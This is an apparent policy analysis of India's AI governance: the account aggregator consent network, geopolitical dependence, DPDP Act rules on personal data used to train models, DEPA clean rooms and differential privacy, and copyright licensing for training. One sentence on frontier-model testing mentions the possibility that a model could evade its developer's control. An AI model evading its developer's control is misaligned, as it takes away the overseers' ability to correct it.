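An Indian model is expected to appeal to other countries mainly because of cost. Ravindran's committee argued in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* that deploying AI at scale can be prohibitively expensive in the Global South, and that governments can lower the cost by building on digital public infrastructure. A poor country would also struggle to staff an equivalent of the EU's AI Office, and the United States has no general federal statute for it to copy. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, made an early version of this argument, suggesting that India could offer developing countries an alternative framework suited to their priorities. In *India's New AI Guidelines*, Subimal Bhattacharjee thinks India's consultative "third path" could transform developing economies, though he adds that much depends on implementation.

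India could drop its objection to a separate AI law without abandoning a third model. Jeet Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, wants India to pass an AI statute that builds on its digital public infrastructure, borrows the risk-based design of the EU's AI Act and holds the state to the same standard as business. *The door is open* (2026), an opinion article in Hindustan Times, also expects Indian legislation to set an example for emerging economies. However, a statute like Pattanaik's would bring the Indian model considerably closer to the EU's.

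### How the account aggregator network works

India's most developed techno-legal system is the account aggregator network, through which people share financial records by consent. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) sets the network's rules in directions that replaced a 2016 version.

Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan and the lender wants to see her bank statements. The lender asks for them through an account aggregator, a licensed company that does nothing except carry such requests and the data they produce. The aggregator shows her what the lender wants. If she agrees, it creates a consent record in a standard format, which has to contain:

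- her identity, and the financial information requested
- the purpose of the request and the recipients of the information
- the dates on which the consent was created and expires
- the aggregator's identity and signature
- an address that receives a notification each time someone uses the record to obtain data.

The aggregator presents this record to her bank. The bank checks that the consent is valid, that the dates and the intended use match, and that the aggregator is genuine. It then signs the data digitally and sends it in real time. The aggregator verifies the lender's identity and passes the data on. It is not allowed to keep a copy, use the data for itself or ask for her banking password. She can later revoke all or part of her consent, and auditors can check the record.

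The data therefore stays with the bank until someone presents a valid record, and the bank's software should refuse any request without one. Under an ordinary privacy law, by contrast, a bank that shares data improperly may face a fine months later.

The network has grown quickly. CGAP's *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India* counted 39 million linked accounts in December 2023 and 120 million a year later. By September 2026 customers had linked more than 310 million accounts and the network had fulfilled more than 500 million consents, according to Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026). Sahamati is the industry body that the Reserve Bank recognised in June as the network's self-regulator. Lenders used the network for 8.4 per cent of retail and small-business lending by value in the year to March 2026. One reason is a reciprocity rule,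 under which a bank that wants to receive customers' data through the network must also supply the data it holds.

These figures do not show how much control customers have. The lender sets the terms of the request, and a customer who dislikes one of them cannot edit it. Sahamati's guidelines explain that she has to get the lender to send a corrected request, outside the aggregator's system. Someone who needs a loan is in a poor position to negotiate how many months of statements the lender sees. Sahamati has responded with "fair use templates", which cap what a lender may request for a given purpose. In a presentation on the templates, Sahamati (2026) makes aggregators responsible for detecting and blocking requests that exceed the caps. According to Sahamati, institutions had made about 1,972 million consent requests by July 2026, and the network had fulfilled 493 million. The gap includes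 abandoned applications and system failures as well as refusals, but it suggests that agreement is not automatic.

The technical protection ends when the data reaches the lender. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* acknowledges that neither the customer nor her bank can then see how the lender uses the data. iSPIRT, the Indian technology think tank that first designed this consent architecture, has no motive to exaggerate the problem. The Reserve Bank forbids any use the customer hasn't consented to, but enforcing this rule requires inspectors and penalties, as it would in Europe.

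Licensing matters as much as code. Every lender on the network must be registered with a financial regulator, and the Reserve Bank can cancel an aggregator's registration. The DPDP Act's consent managers will extend the idea beyond finance, but a foreign developer of frontier models needs no Indian licence that a regulator could cancel. Such a developer also collects much of its training text from the open web, with no equivalent of the bank standing in between. iSPIRT has proposed extending the consent architecture to AI training, and in *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* it considers whether individual consent can protect people there.

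For AI systems, Ravindran's committee suggested techno-legal tools for authenticating content, preserving privacy and reducing bias. These could be useful, but they would not reveal whether a model can evade its developer's control or help someone attack a power grid. Evaluators have to test the model itself to find that out, and they may need access that ordinary customers do not have. India could make such testing compulsory only with a conventional legal power.

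### What "counterweight" could mean

Supporters of the third model often describe India as a counterweight to the large powers. This could mean that India has different rules at home, leads a coalition of developing countries, or can veto rules written elsewhere. Evidence that India plays one of these roles is easily mistaken for evidence that it plays another.

**Different rules at home** are the least demanding version of an independent model, and India already has them for personal data. They affect frontier models if developers have to change a product or a training practice for Indian users, whether or not other governments approve of the rules.

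**A coalition** requires other governments to adopt some part of the Indian model, but so far they have mostly agreed to share tools. Varsha Radhakrishnan of CPPR, a think tank in Kochi, reports that 22 countries endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, a repository of safety tests and auditing methods that came out of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Each country can use the tools under its own laws. The 22 include France, Japan and the United Kingdom, so the group is not a bloc of developing countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) said that a sister project for sharing successful uses of AI could end up underused, like many multilateral initiatives. The countries India hopes to lead also have their own interests. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, points out that Rwanda, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates are competing for AI investment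 too.

There is little sign that India has a veto, meaning the power to block or weaken rules made in Brussels, Washington or an international body. The EU does not need India's consent to regulate models sold in Europe. Bar and Bench's *Between Brussels and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?* observes that Indian companies selling AI abroad will have to follow the EU's AI Act and American state laws. India can refuse to sign international texts, but the Osaka Declaration went ahead without it. The veto Radhakrishnan describes is Washington's rejection of global governance, which limits what any Indian initiative can achieve because the most powerful developers are American.

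### Is there a model?

Before the summit, the AI Now Institute asked whether India's third way was substantive or symbolic, and leaned towards symbolic. In its view, the Indian government no longer treats governance as its own job and has left it to code and unenforceable voluntary promises. The AI guidelines give this view some support by advising regulators to "avoid compliance-heavy regimes". Radhakrishnan is more sympathetic to India's aims, but she places its approach closer to the American model than to the European one, because India emphasizes opportunity much more than risk and does not promote binding regulation. Law School Policy Review (2026) asks more neutrally whether the reliance on soft law is a strategic choice or an oversight.

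AI Now also disputes the record of digital public infrastructure. Automated welfare eligibility checks have wrongly denied people benefits, with little accountability for the errors. India's open payments protocol was supposed to reduce dependence on large technology companies, yet Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate it.

Defenders deny that India has chosen to have no rules. Policy Circle's *The third way* describes "regulation by design" as a middle course between no rules and too many. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, has said that the *India AI Governance Guidelines* do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems. *AI governance guidelines*, by the consultancy EY, defends waiting to legislate. It argues that the proposed incident database would let legislators work from experience instead of hypothetical fears, and that in the meantime courts can apply existing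 law, which EY calls a slow but more robust solution.

Prasada's reply is weak because the guidelines are not binding, so any prohibition has to come from another law. The account aggregator network is a better answer, since the Reserve Bank has written detailed, binding rules for it and can enforce them. It shows that Indian regulators can make the techno-legal approach work in a licensed industry. The sceptics are mostly right about frontier models, because no Indian regulator has done anything comparable for them.

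EY's case for waiting is reasonable for harms that are common, visible and individually small, such as a biased loan decision, because courts and incident reports can correct them over time. It is much weaker for a rare disaster, when the first report may arrive after most of the damage. A government worried about AI-assisted attacks on its banks or power stations would want to know what a model can do before people start using it.

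### Foreign models, foreign chips and neutrality

Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026, makes a different objection. Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon argue that a country which hosts foreign computing power, deploys foreign models and sells their deployment as a service to foreign companies "cannot be neutral in this geopolitical climate". They say India is building data centres faster than its own companies can use them, so most of the capacity will serve customers abroad. The United States has more demand for AI computing than it can supply, and wants to sell American systems to third countries before China offers them a complete alternative. Indian IT companies could deploy those systems in the same developing countries that supporters of the third model hope India will lead.

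Tiwari and Goujon do not think India will automatically align with the United States. They expect New Delhi to ask for reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a strategic role in allied production. India also has incentives to work with China. Chinese developers short of computing power would like to rent Indian capacity, and Chinese models appeal to Indian developers who have struggled to build frontier models from scratch.

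Shreya Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026) accepts that India is dependent but denies that it must therefore choose a side. It proposes "managed interdependence", in which a country builds strength in particular areas and spreads its remaining dependence across several partners. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Wyckoff, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same strategy as a practical alternative to full sovereignty. Joshi's main example is a supercomputer that the Emirati group G42 and the American chip company Cerebras have agreed to set up in India. It will have Emirati funding and American chips, but it will operate under Indian rules and its data will stay in India.

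The example shows that a country can set terms for technology it does not make, but Joshi's account of the Emirates suggests that the supply may not be secure. The Emirates tried to work with both American and Chinese companies until 2023, when Washington restricted exports to them because of their Chinese ties. They then cut back on Chinese technology and aligned their security standards with America's. Investing in American companies and hosting their supercomputers gave them some leverage, but only within an alliance with America. Washington may be slower to threaten India, which is a much larger market. Still, the American order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 made no exception for India.

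Another reply is that India does not need the best models. Urvashi Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, argues that India's opportunity is to show how AI can be useful to ordinary people, and that it should manage its dependence strategically. This would make a sudden loss of access to a frontier model less damaging, but it would also weaken India's claim to influence how developers build such models. Indian experts have not agreed on what independence would mean. IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026) describes a December meeting at which participants were still working towards a practical definition for policy, procurement and investment.

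Rhodium's argument is convincing about geopolitics but less so about regulation. The EU also relies heavily on American chips and models, yet it has imposed duties on the companies that make them. Dependence makes some rules harder to impose, especially those that Washington regards as discriminatory, but it doesn't make every rule impossible. The argument from dependence is strongest against an Indian veto and weakest against different rules at home.

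### What would count against each view

The claim that India has a third model would be stronger if India regulated AI through sector regulators and compulsory technical standards, such as logs or content labels that developers have to build into their products, and other governments then copied those rules. Exports of Indian payment software would not be enough to support it, because a country can adopt the software without adopting any rules for AI. An Indian statute built around the EU's computing thresholds and a central AI regulator would count against the claim, as would several more years in which no other government copied an Indian rule on AI models.

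Those who see India's model as mainly an absence of rules should expect draft guidelines to stay voluntary, developers to report incidents only when they choose to, and any new law to cover deepfakes but not the underlying models. A single enforceable duty on frontier developers would weaken their case, and a fine for breaching it would weaken it much more. The telecom regulator's draft is not yet evidence against them, and adopting it would not change that unless it were binding.

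In Rhodium's view, India should soften rules that Washington strongly objects to and exclude Chinese technology from sensitive systems in exchange for access to American models. The clearest evidence against this view would be an Indian rule that cost American developers money and stayed in force despite Washington's objections, without India losing access. It would also count against this view if Indian government systems openly used Chinese models and American supplies continued.

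## Personal data for training AI models

AI developers train on two main kinds of personal data: text and images copied from the open web, and records that people have entrusted to a company or institution, such as chat logs, hospital files and bank statements. When the DPDP Act takes full effect on 13 May 2027, Indian law will be looser than European law about what people have published themselves and stricter about most other personal data. The government can still change this by notification, and an industry body has asked it to.

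Almost every step of training counts as processing under the Act. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva lists collecting a dataset, cleaning and labelling it, training or fine-tuning a model on it, and sending it to a cloud provider. A developer will need consent for each of these steps unless the step falls under one of the nine listed uses or an exclusion or exemption applies.

### Public data

Under section 3(c)(ii), the Act does not cover personal data that the data principal has "made or caused to be made publicly available", or that someone else must publish under Indian law. The drafters' example of the first kind is a woman who reveals personal data on social media while blogging her views. Under the Act, a developer may train on her posts without telling her and has no duty to secure, correct or delete them. Copyright may still restrict how the developer uses them.

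Few countries exclude public data from their data protection laws as broadly as India does. *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI*, by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares India's exclusion with foreign laws. Singapore does not require consent for the use of public data, but the rest of its statute still applies. China lets companies use data that people have disclosed, within a reasonable scope and with regard to those people's interests. The GDPR has no exemption for public data.

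The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explained what this means for developers in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026). It accepts that consent is rarely workable, because a company that scrapes the web has no relationship with the people whose data it collects. It expects developers to rely on legitimate interests instead, and to justify doing so with safeguards. These include deciding what data they need before they start, avoiding websites that block crawlers or that mainly minors use, filtering out identifiers such as phone numbers, and publishing their sources.

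In the EDPB's examples, a company will generally pass the balancing test if it trains a text model only on freely accessible material that people have clearly made public, and takes steps to stop the model from memorising and repeating it. A company that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no protection against misuse, will not pass. The consultation closed on 30 October, according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), so the details may change.

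Europe therefore permits much scraping, but developers must justify it and let people object. In *Consent That Was Never Asked* (2026), Singh, a law student in Lucknow, argues that India should require more than it does. Singh distinguishes between agreeing to let people see your information and agreeing to have it collected in bulk. A person reading a profile takes in one page at a time, whereas a model trained on millions of posts can combine scattered details to infer things about someone's health or politics that no single post revealed. This is a good objection to excluding public data from every duty in the Act. However, rules on training would only partly solve the problem, because a chatbot with a search tool can assemble the same details when a user asks about someone.

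The exclusion probably matters more to Indian developers than to the largest foreign ones. A company that sells its model in Europe has to build filters and opt-out systems for European data anyway. It often cannot tell from a scraped page where the person described lives, so it may find it simplest to filter everything the same way. An Indian company that serves only Indian customers does not have this reason to filter or offer opt-outs.

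### Four records about one person

Suppose a company offers a chatbot in India, Europe and the United States, and trains a new model after May 2027. Its dataset contains four records about a woman called Meera: a film review she posted publicly, her entry as a director in the official company register, a photo of her that a friend posted publicly, and her private conversations with the chatbot. The table shows what the company would have to do, depending on where she lived.

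| | India | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Her public post** | Nothing; the Act does not apply | Show a legitimate interest, publish information about the scraping, and let her object | Usually nothing; state privacy laws generally exclude such posts |
| **Her entry in the company register** | Nothing, because the law requires its publication | The same as for her post | Usually nothing; state privacy laws exclude most government records |
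| **Her friend's photo** | Obtain Meera's consent, unless she caused the photo to be made public | Show a legitimate interest, which is harder when she did not publish it | No general duty to ask; Illinois requires consent for scans of face geometry |
| **Her private chats** | Obtain her consent to training | Obtain consent or show a legitimate interest; stricter rules for health and other sensitive data | Keep to its own privacy policy; special rules for some health records and for children under thirteen |

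How the Act treats the post depends on what "publicly available" means, which the Act does not define. A post that only approved followers can read presumably does not qualify. One that anybody can read after opening a free account is harder to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum also asks what happens if someone takes a post down after a developer has copied it. In Europe, the treatment of a post depends partly on the website. The EDPB thinks people can expect scraping on a platform that allows it and tells them so, but not on one that blocks crawlers and rules out AI training.

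Only a **register** under Indian law counts, so an entry in Britain's company register would not come under this part of the exclusion. The EDPB recommends government registries as reliable sources, but it also suggests leaving out registers where anyone can look up a name and address, since people may not realise how accessible their details are.

Indian law is stricter than European law about the photo. The Act exempts Meera's friend, who posted it for personal reasons, but not a company that later trains on it. None of the nine uses the Act permits without consent applies, so the company needs Meera's consent, even though it may not know her name or how to contact her. A European developer could argue that its interests outweigh hers. California is more permissive still, because its privacy law treats information as public if someone shared it with another person without restricting the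 audience and the recipient published it.

Because there is no legitimate interests ground, the company needs Meera's consent to train on her **chats**. She typed her questions to get answers, so the company cannot claim that she volunteered them for training. It has to name training as a purpose when it asks for consent, and it probably cannot refuse her the chatbot if she declines, because consent must be unconditional. If she had written about her sister's illness, her consent would not cover that information, since she cannot consent on behalf of another adult. If Meera were seventeen, the company would need verifiable consent from a parent.

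A company that trains on conversations unless users object would therefore have to change its default in India. For developers that want to learn from their users, this requirement is the most demanding part of Indian law. The company might have to do less in Europe, where offering an opt-out can help justify relying on legitimate interest, and less still in most of the United States. The Federal Trade Commission has warned companies against quietly rewriting their privacy policies to permit AI training, but a company that clearly discloses the practice from the start can usually train on the data.

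### The request for an exemption

A developer cannot easily separate Meera's post from her friend's photo in a dataset of billions of web pages. One page may contain a person's own words, replies that mention other people, and a picture that somebody else took. Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout still leaves AI training and bias in a legal* (2025) reports that policy experts consider the test in section 3 extremely difficult to apply to such mixed datasets. The Act requires companies to prove consent but does not state who must prove that data was public.

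In August 2025 the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body that represents Indian and foreign technology companies, asked the government to exempt AI training. It argued that developers cannot verify who made a piece of personal data public. Two of its members dissented: Reliance Jio, India's largest mobile operator, and Culver Max, which runs Sony's television channels in India.

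The association is right about verification, but its remedy is broader than necessary. California lets a business treat information as public if it has a "reasonable basis to believe" that the person lawfully made it available to the general public. India could adopt a similar test, which would protect a developer that made honest mistakes but not one that knowingly collected leaked records. Alternatively, it could add a legitimate interests ground with conditions like Europe's.

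Privacy objections to the existing exclusion are stronger against IAMAI's proposal, because a general exemption would cover what other people publish about Meera as well as the film review she chose to publish. Singh would keep section 3(c)(ii) but attach duties to it. Large developers would have to publish a summary of their training sources, as the EU's AI Act already requires, and people could object to the use of particular content through the Data Protection Board. Academic and non-commercial developers would be exempt from the heavier duties. Singh puts transparency before consent because, she argues, nobody can currently tell harmless training from abuse.

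Ministers could grant IAMAI's request under section 17(5), which lets them exempt any data fiduciary or class of data fiduciaries. They would not have to consider the volume or nature of the data, although they must do so when relieving startups of some duties. They must use the power within five years of commencement, which for each provision means the day it takes effect, so the five years run from May 2027 to May 2032. An exemption issued on the last day could continue long afterwards. Someone could challenge an exemption in court as a disproportionate intrusion on the right to privacy, but developers could rely on it until a court intervened.

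The government does not appear to have answered IAMAI publicly. The final DPDP Rules, published three months after the request, contain no special exemption for AI training. The AI Governance Guidelines, from the same month, treat the scope of the public-data exclusion as still needing clarification. Neither document amounts to a refusal, since the government can grant an exemption without changing the Rules and has little reason to hurry before 2027.

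If the government exempted developers on the condition that they publish their sources and honour objections, the result would be close to European practice, even though the statute has no legitimate interests ground.

### Could training count as research?

Developers may not need a new exemption if they can use the existing research exemption. Section 17(2)(b) exempts processing necessary for "research, archiving or statistical purposes" from the whole Act, provided that nobody uses the data to take a decision specific to a data principal and the processing meets standards set by the government.

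The standards, in a schedule to the DPDP Rules, are general. The processing must be lawful and limited to the data necessary for the research. Whoever is in charge of it must make reasonable efforts to keep the data accurate, protect it against breaches, delete it when it is no longer needed, and take responsibility for meeting the standards. The schedule does not require researchers to get approval from an ethics committee, publish their results or work for a university. Before the Rules came out, the Future of Privacy Forum asked whether private companies could use the exemption, and the Rules do not exclude them.

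A frontier developer could argue that it qualifies. Training a general-purpose model is experimental, often without knowing in advance what the model will be able to do, and the developer does not use Meera's photo to decide anything about her. But the developer also intends to sell the model, and a regulator could reasonably regard the training as manufacturing. The condition on decisions is also harder to meet for specialised models. If a bank trains a model on old customers' records to judge new applicants, it is arguably using personal data to make decisions about individuals.

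The narrower reading of the research exemption seems better. If all model training counted as research, companies could train on private chats and hospital files without consent, and much of the Act would have no effect on AI. Parliament would also have had little reason to write a separate rule for public data. Still, neither the Act nor the Rules define research, and the Board has not yet heard a complaint. A cautious company would avoid relying on the exemption for its main product, though others might rely on it.

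### Developers abroad and data about foreigners

Companies train most frontier models outside India. Section 3(b) extends the Act to processing abroad if it is "in connection with any activity related to offering of goods or services" to people in India. This could cover training a model that the developer then sells to Indians. A developer might argue that the training had no such connection because it built the model for the whole world and only later decided to launch it in India. A court would have to decide, but the first reading fits the wording better.

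The Act places no duties on companies for what they do abroad if they offer no goods or services in India. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that these companies could therefore profile Indians or scrape data that Indians never made public. The GDPR is broader because it also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. India's 2019 bill would have covered profiling from abroad, but the government withdrew it, and Parliament left that provision out of the 2023 Act.

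Few of the largest chatbot companies could use this gap, because they want Indian customers. It is more useful to a foreign firm that compiles datasets and sells them to developers outside India. It may also help a foreign laboratory that publishes an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) without selling services in India, though it is unclear whether a free download counts as offering goods or services. An Indian company that adapts such a model is responsible for the data it adds, but not for what the original developer did abroad.

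If a foreign company trains its model in an Indian data centre, the Act covers the digital personal data it processes there, wherever the people the data describes live and whether or not the company has Indian customers. This rule alone would discourage foreign companies from sending work to India, but the exemption for outsourcing contracts in section 17(1)(d) also applies to AI training. For data about people outside India, the exemption removes the duties on notice, consent and erasure, and any restriction on transfers out of the country.

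Under Indian law, an Indian firm can therefore label medical scans of American patients for an American developer without the patients' consent. An Indian data centre can process foreigners' data for a foreign client on the same terms. The exemption does not cover Indians' data in the same training set. It also does not cover foreigners' data that an Indian developer collects for its own model, because the developer has no foreign client. Such a developer would need a German's consent to use a photo of them that a friend had posted, while an Indian contractor working for a foreign client would not. The exemption supports India's outsourcing and data centre industries more than its AI developers.

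### Withdrawal and erasure after training

Suppose Meera agreed to let the company train on her chats but changes her mind a year later, so the company has to stop using them and erase them. It can easily delete the stored conversations and leave them out of future training, but removing their effect on the existing model is difficult. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters, and each conversation may have changed a great many of them very slightly, so the company cannot look up the changes Meera's chats made and undo them.

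Engineers do not yet have a dependable way to remove particular data from a trained model, a process called machine unlearning. The think tank iSPIRT describes it as an unsolved problem unless the developer retrains the model from scratch at a cost of millions of dollars. The EDPB acknowledges that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model". Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB's candour but criticises it for not always adjusting its requirements to match. India is funding research on the problem, including a machine unlearning project at IIT Jodhpur that is one of the government's AI safety projects (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

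Indian companies seem to expect a lenient rule. Industry experts interviewed for *Training AI models using data may need a rethink* (Kawale and Aryan, 2025) said that a company could delete the data from its repositories and keep the trained model, which would work as well as before. The Act partly supports this view. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so the original training stays legal. A company may also refuse an erasure request if it needs the data for the purpose to which the person agreed, and it could argue that running the model is part of that purpose. That argument is weaker once the person withdraws consent, because the company may then keep the data only if a law requires it.

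Much depends on whether the model contains personal data. Under the Act, data is personal if it concerns someone identifiable "by or in relation to such data". If Meera's chats merely made the model slightly better at Hindi grammar, nobody can identify her from its parameters. If the model has memorised her phone number and outputs it to a stranger, the company is disclosing her personal data and can hardly claim to have stopped processing it. An output filter that blocks the number would prevent the disclosure, though the number might remain in the model. The EDPB accepts filters as an interim measure for sensitive data and expects developers to consider unlearning as the technology improves.

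Section 12 also limits India's right to erasure to data for which the person has previously given consent, including data she volunteered. Meera could ask the company to erase her chats, but she has no such right over her friend's photo, because nobody asked for her consent. She would have to complain that the company broke the law by using it. In Europe, unlawful processing is a ground for demanding erasure.

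The Board might be able to order a company to destroy or retrain a model, as well as fine it. Once the relevant sections take effect, the Board can issue any directions it considers necessary, after a hearing and with written reasons, and companies must obey them. The US Federal Trade Commission issued a similar order in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face recognition models built with users' photos. For a frontier developer, such an order would be far more serious than the maximum fine for processing data without a valid ground, which is under 6 million US dollars. But it would be hard to enforce against a company whose models and staff are abroad.

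### How DEPA for AI Training would work

India's government is also trying to open private data to developers through technology. On 30 October 2026, S. Krishnan, the head of MeitY, unveiled a draft handbook for the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training, which the ministry prepared with iSPIRT. According to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026), the framework is meant to let startups, researchers and companies train on data that is now inaccessible inside hospitals, banks and public agencies. While the account aggregator network moves one customer's records to a lender with her consent, this system would let developers train on large collections of records from which the provider has removed identifying details.

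The drafters recognise that removing names and identity numbers is not enough, because someone could still re-identify people by combining the remaining details. They therefore propose to control where the training happens and what comes out of it. From the components that iSPIRT describes, a training run would go roughly as follows:

1. A hospital describes its dataset, and a developer finds it through a data exchange platform.
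2. They sign an electronic contract that sets the permitted purpose, the privacy safeguards and any payment. Software enforces its terms.
3. The training takes place in a "confidential clean room", an isolated computing environment that can prove cryptographically that no one has tampered with it.
4. The training software uses differential privacy to limit what the model can reveal about any individual.
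5. The developer receives the trained model but never sees the raw records. A ledger keeps the contract, the proof from the clean room and the amount of privacy protection used up.

Differential privacy has an exact definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular patient and the other does not. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

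Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The patient's presence can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a very small allowance, δ. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether she was in the data. With ε = 1 it is about 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is above 22,000, which on its own guarantees very little privacy. Developers usually achieve this by capping how much any one record can change the model at each step and adding random noise. Each further training run on the same data uses up more of the "privacy budget", so the hospital has to decide when to stop. The promise of privacy means little until someone sets ε, and a smaller value usually makes the model less accurate.

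The technology also does not give the hospital a legal ground for using the data. If someone could re-identify the patients, their records are still personal data when they enter the clean room, and the hospital needs consent or an exemption. Singh notes that the Act has no standard for anonymisation, so the hospital cannot be sure when its records stop being personal. Sundaram, Vaswani and colleagues, who designed the system, argue in *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for Training Machine Learning (ML) Models* that India needs a techno-legal approach as well as statutes that protect consent.

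iSPIRT would nonetheless like to rely less on individual consent, and it has a good example. When a Canadian stroke registry required patients to opt in, few did, and those who did were not typical. Of the patients who consented, 6.9 per cent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 per cent of those who did not. A model trained only on the first group would have learned little about the most dangerous strokes. This is a strong argument for an exception for medical research with careful safeguards. It is a much weaker one for letting a company train a commercial chatbot on the same files.

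Critics have objected that the handbook benefits institutions and model builders but overlooks the people whose data is used. iSPIRT replies that individuals could join "data collaboratives", which would bargain for royalties or other benefits on their behalf, including with global AI laboratories. The contracts would make such payments possible, but a hospital could instead keep the money, since the system, according to iSPIRT, does not prescribe any one business model.

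Frontier developers could do little with the software as the think tank iSPIRT has described it. iSPIRT's undated update *DEPA-Training* lists trial projects on brain tumour scans, credit defaults and Covid-19. The software then supported relatively small models for images and tables, and iSPIRT still planned to add fine-tuning for large language models. Training a frontier model from scratch takes a vast number of chips working together for months, far beyond anything iSPIRT has shown in a clean room. A developer could more plausibly bring in a finished model and fine-tune it on Indian medical or financial records, but it would first have to trust the clean room with a model it normally keeps secret.

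The system also lacks the Indian data that these companies probably want most. Singh argues that they are short of good text in languages other than English and Mandarin, and that Indians produce enormous amounts of it on social media, often mixing English with Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. Much of that text is already free to use under section 3(c)(ii). Hospital and bank records would mainly attract companies that build specialised products, and India's own startups may need them more than a frontier laboratory does. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports that the first pilots will be in finance and healthcare, and that the plans include agreements for sharing data across borders. Those agreements will have to settle whether foreign developers can take part and whether a model trained on Indian patients' records may leave the country.

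## Copyrighted works and payment for training

The DPDP Act lets a developer train on the film review that Meera posted publicly, but Meera still owns the copyright in it. Copyright covers the way someone expresses something, and authors keep it even when they let everyone read their work for free. Copyright and data protection rights can also belong to different people. If Meera's friend took the photo of her, a developer may need the friend's permission to copy it and Meera's consent to process it.

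Technology companies would like both laws to be permissive. Pandey (2025), in *Meta Hopes India's DPDP Act and Copyright Provisions Can Attract AI Data*, reported that Sunil Abraham, a policy director at Meta, hoped India could become "perhaps the most friendly jurisdiction on the whole planet" for training models. His hope rested on a small change to the data protection rules and on section 52(1)(c) of the Copyright Act, 1957, which permits "transient or incidental storage" of a work to provide links, access or integration, unless the owner has forbidden them. A developer that keeps a copy of much of the web for months of training would struggle to argue that this storage is transient.

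In March 2025, Adarsh Ramanujan, a lawyer advising the Delhi High Court in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI, told the court that Indian law has no exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. In his view, collecting works and training on them could each infringe copyright, even if the works are free to read.

### The European opt-out and American fair use

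The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets AI developers, and anyone else with lawful access to a work, copy it for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable, such as a file that marks a site as off limits to crawlers. Research organisations may mine works for scientific purposes even if the owner has opted out. The AI Act requires model providers to have a copyright policy that respects these opt-outs, and according to its recitals, this duty applies wherever the training took place. The directive gives owners no royalty, but an owner who opts out can try to sell a licence.

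The United States has no specific rule on training, so courts apply the fair use doctrine and weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. If the use is fair, the developer pays nothing and the owner cannot stop it. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in favour of Anthropic and Meta on training with books. The judge in the Anthropic case also held that the company had no right to build a library of pirated copies, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that claim.

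American law is still unsettled. A federal appeals court has ruled against a defunct legal research start-up in a dispute over content from the legal database Westlaw. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. On 4 December 2026, an appeals court revived a suit against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

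### The licence that India's committee proposed

The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, rather than MeitY, handles copyright in India. In April 2025 the department appointed an eight-member committee on AI and copyright, led by Himani Pande, a senior official in the department. On 8 December it published the committee's first working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment*. Most members recommended a mandatory blanket licence, according to The Week's *Govt panel proposes blanket licence for AI firms to use copyrighted works* (2025).

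Under this licence, developers could train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, and would owe royalties in return. They could do so "as a matter of right" (Live Law, *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*), so owners could not refuse. Owners could still put a work behind a paywall, but anyone who lawfully got past it could train on the work. The European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) notes that the committee considered and rejected both a free exception for text and data mining and voluntary licensing.

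A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the royalties. Its members would be organisations, one for each class of work, such as music or books. CRCAT would divide the royalties among these organisations, which would pass them on to creators. Creators would have to register their works to be eligible, but they would not have to join an organisation.

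A government-appointed committee would set the rate. Vajiram and Ravi's *One Nation One Licence*, a guide for Indian civil service candidates, lists its members as senior officials, experts in law, finance and technology, and representatives of developers and CRCAT. The committee would review the rate every three years, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. It would probably start with a flat percentage of a developer's gross global revenue from its commercial AI systems. The working paper does not propose a figure, and BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training* says only that developers would pay a "certain percentage".

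Pande told reporters that developers would pay only once they started earning money from a model, according to a press report carried by LexisNexis. The licence would also cover past training, so companies that had already trained on copyrighted works and were selling the results would owe royalties too.

| | India's proposed licence | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May a developer train without asking?** | Yes, if it has lawful access | Yes, if it has lawful access and the owner has not opted out | Yes, if a court would consider the use fair |
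| **Can the owner refuse?** | No | Yes | Not if the use is fair |
| **Does the owner get paid?** | Yes, after registering the work | Only by agreement | Only by agreement, or after winning or settling a lawsuit |

### What a royalty could amount to

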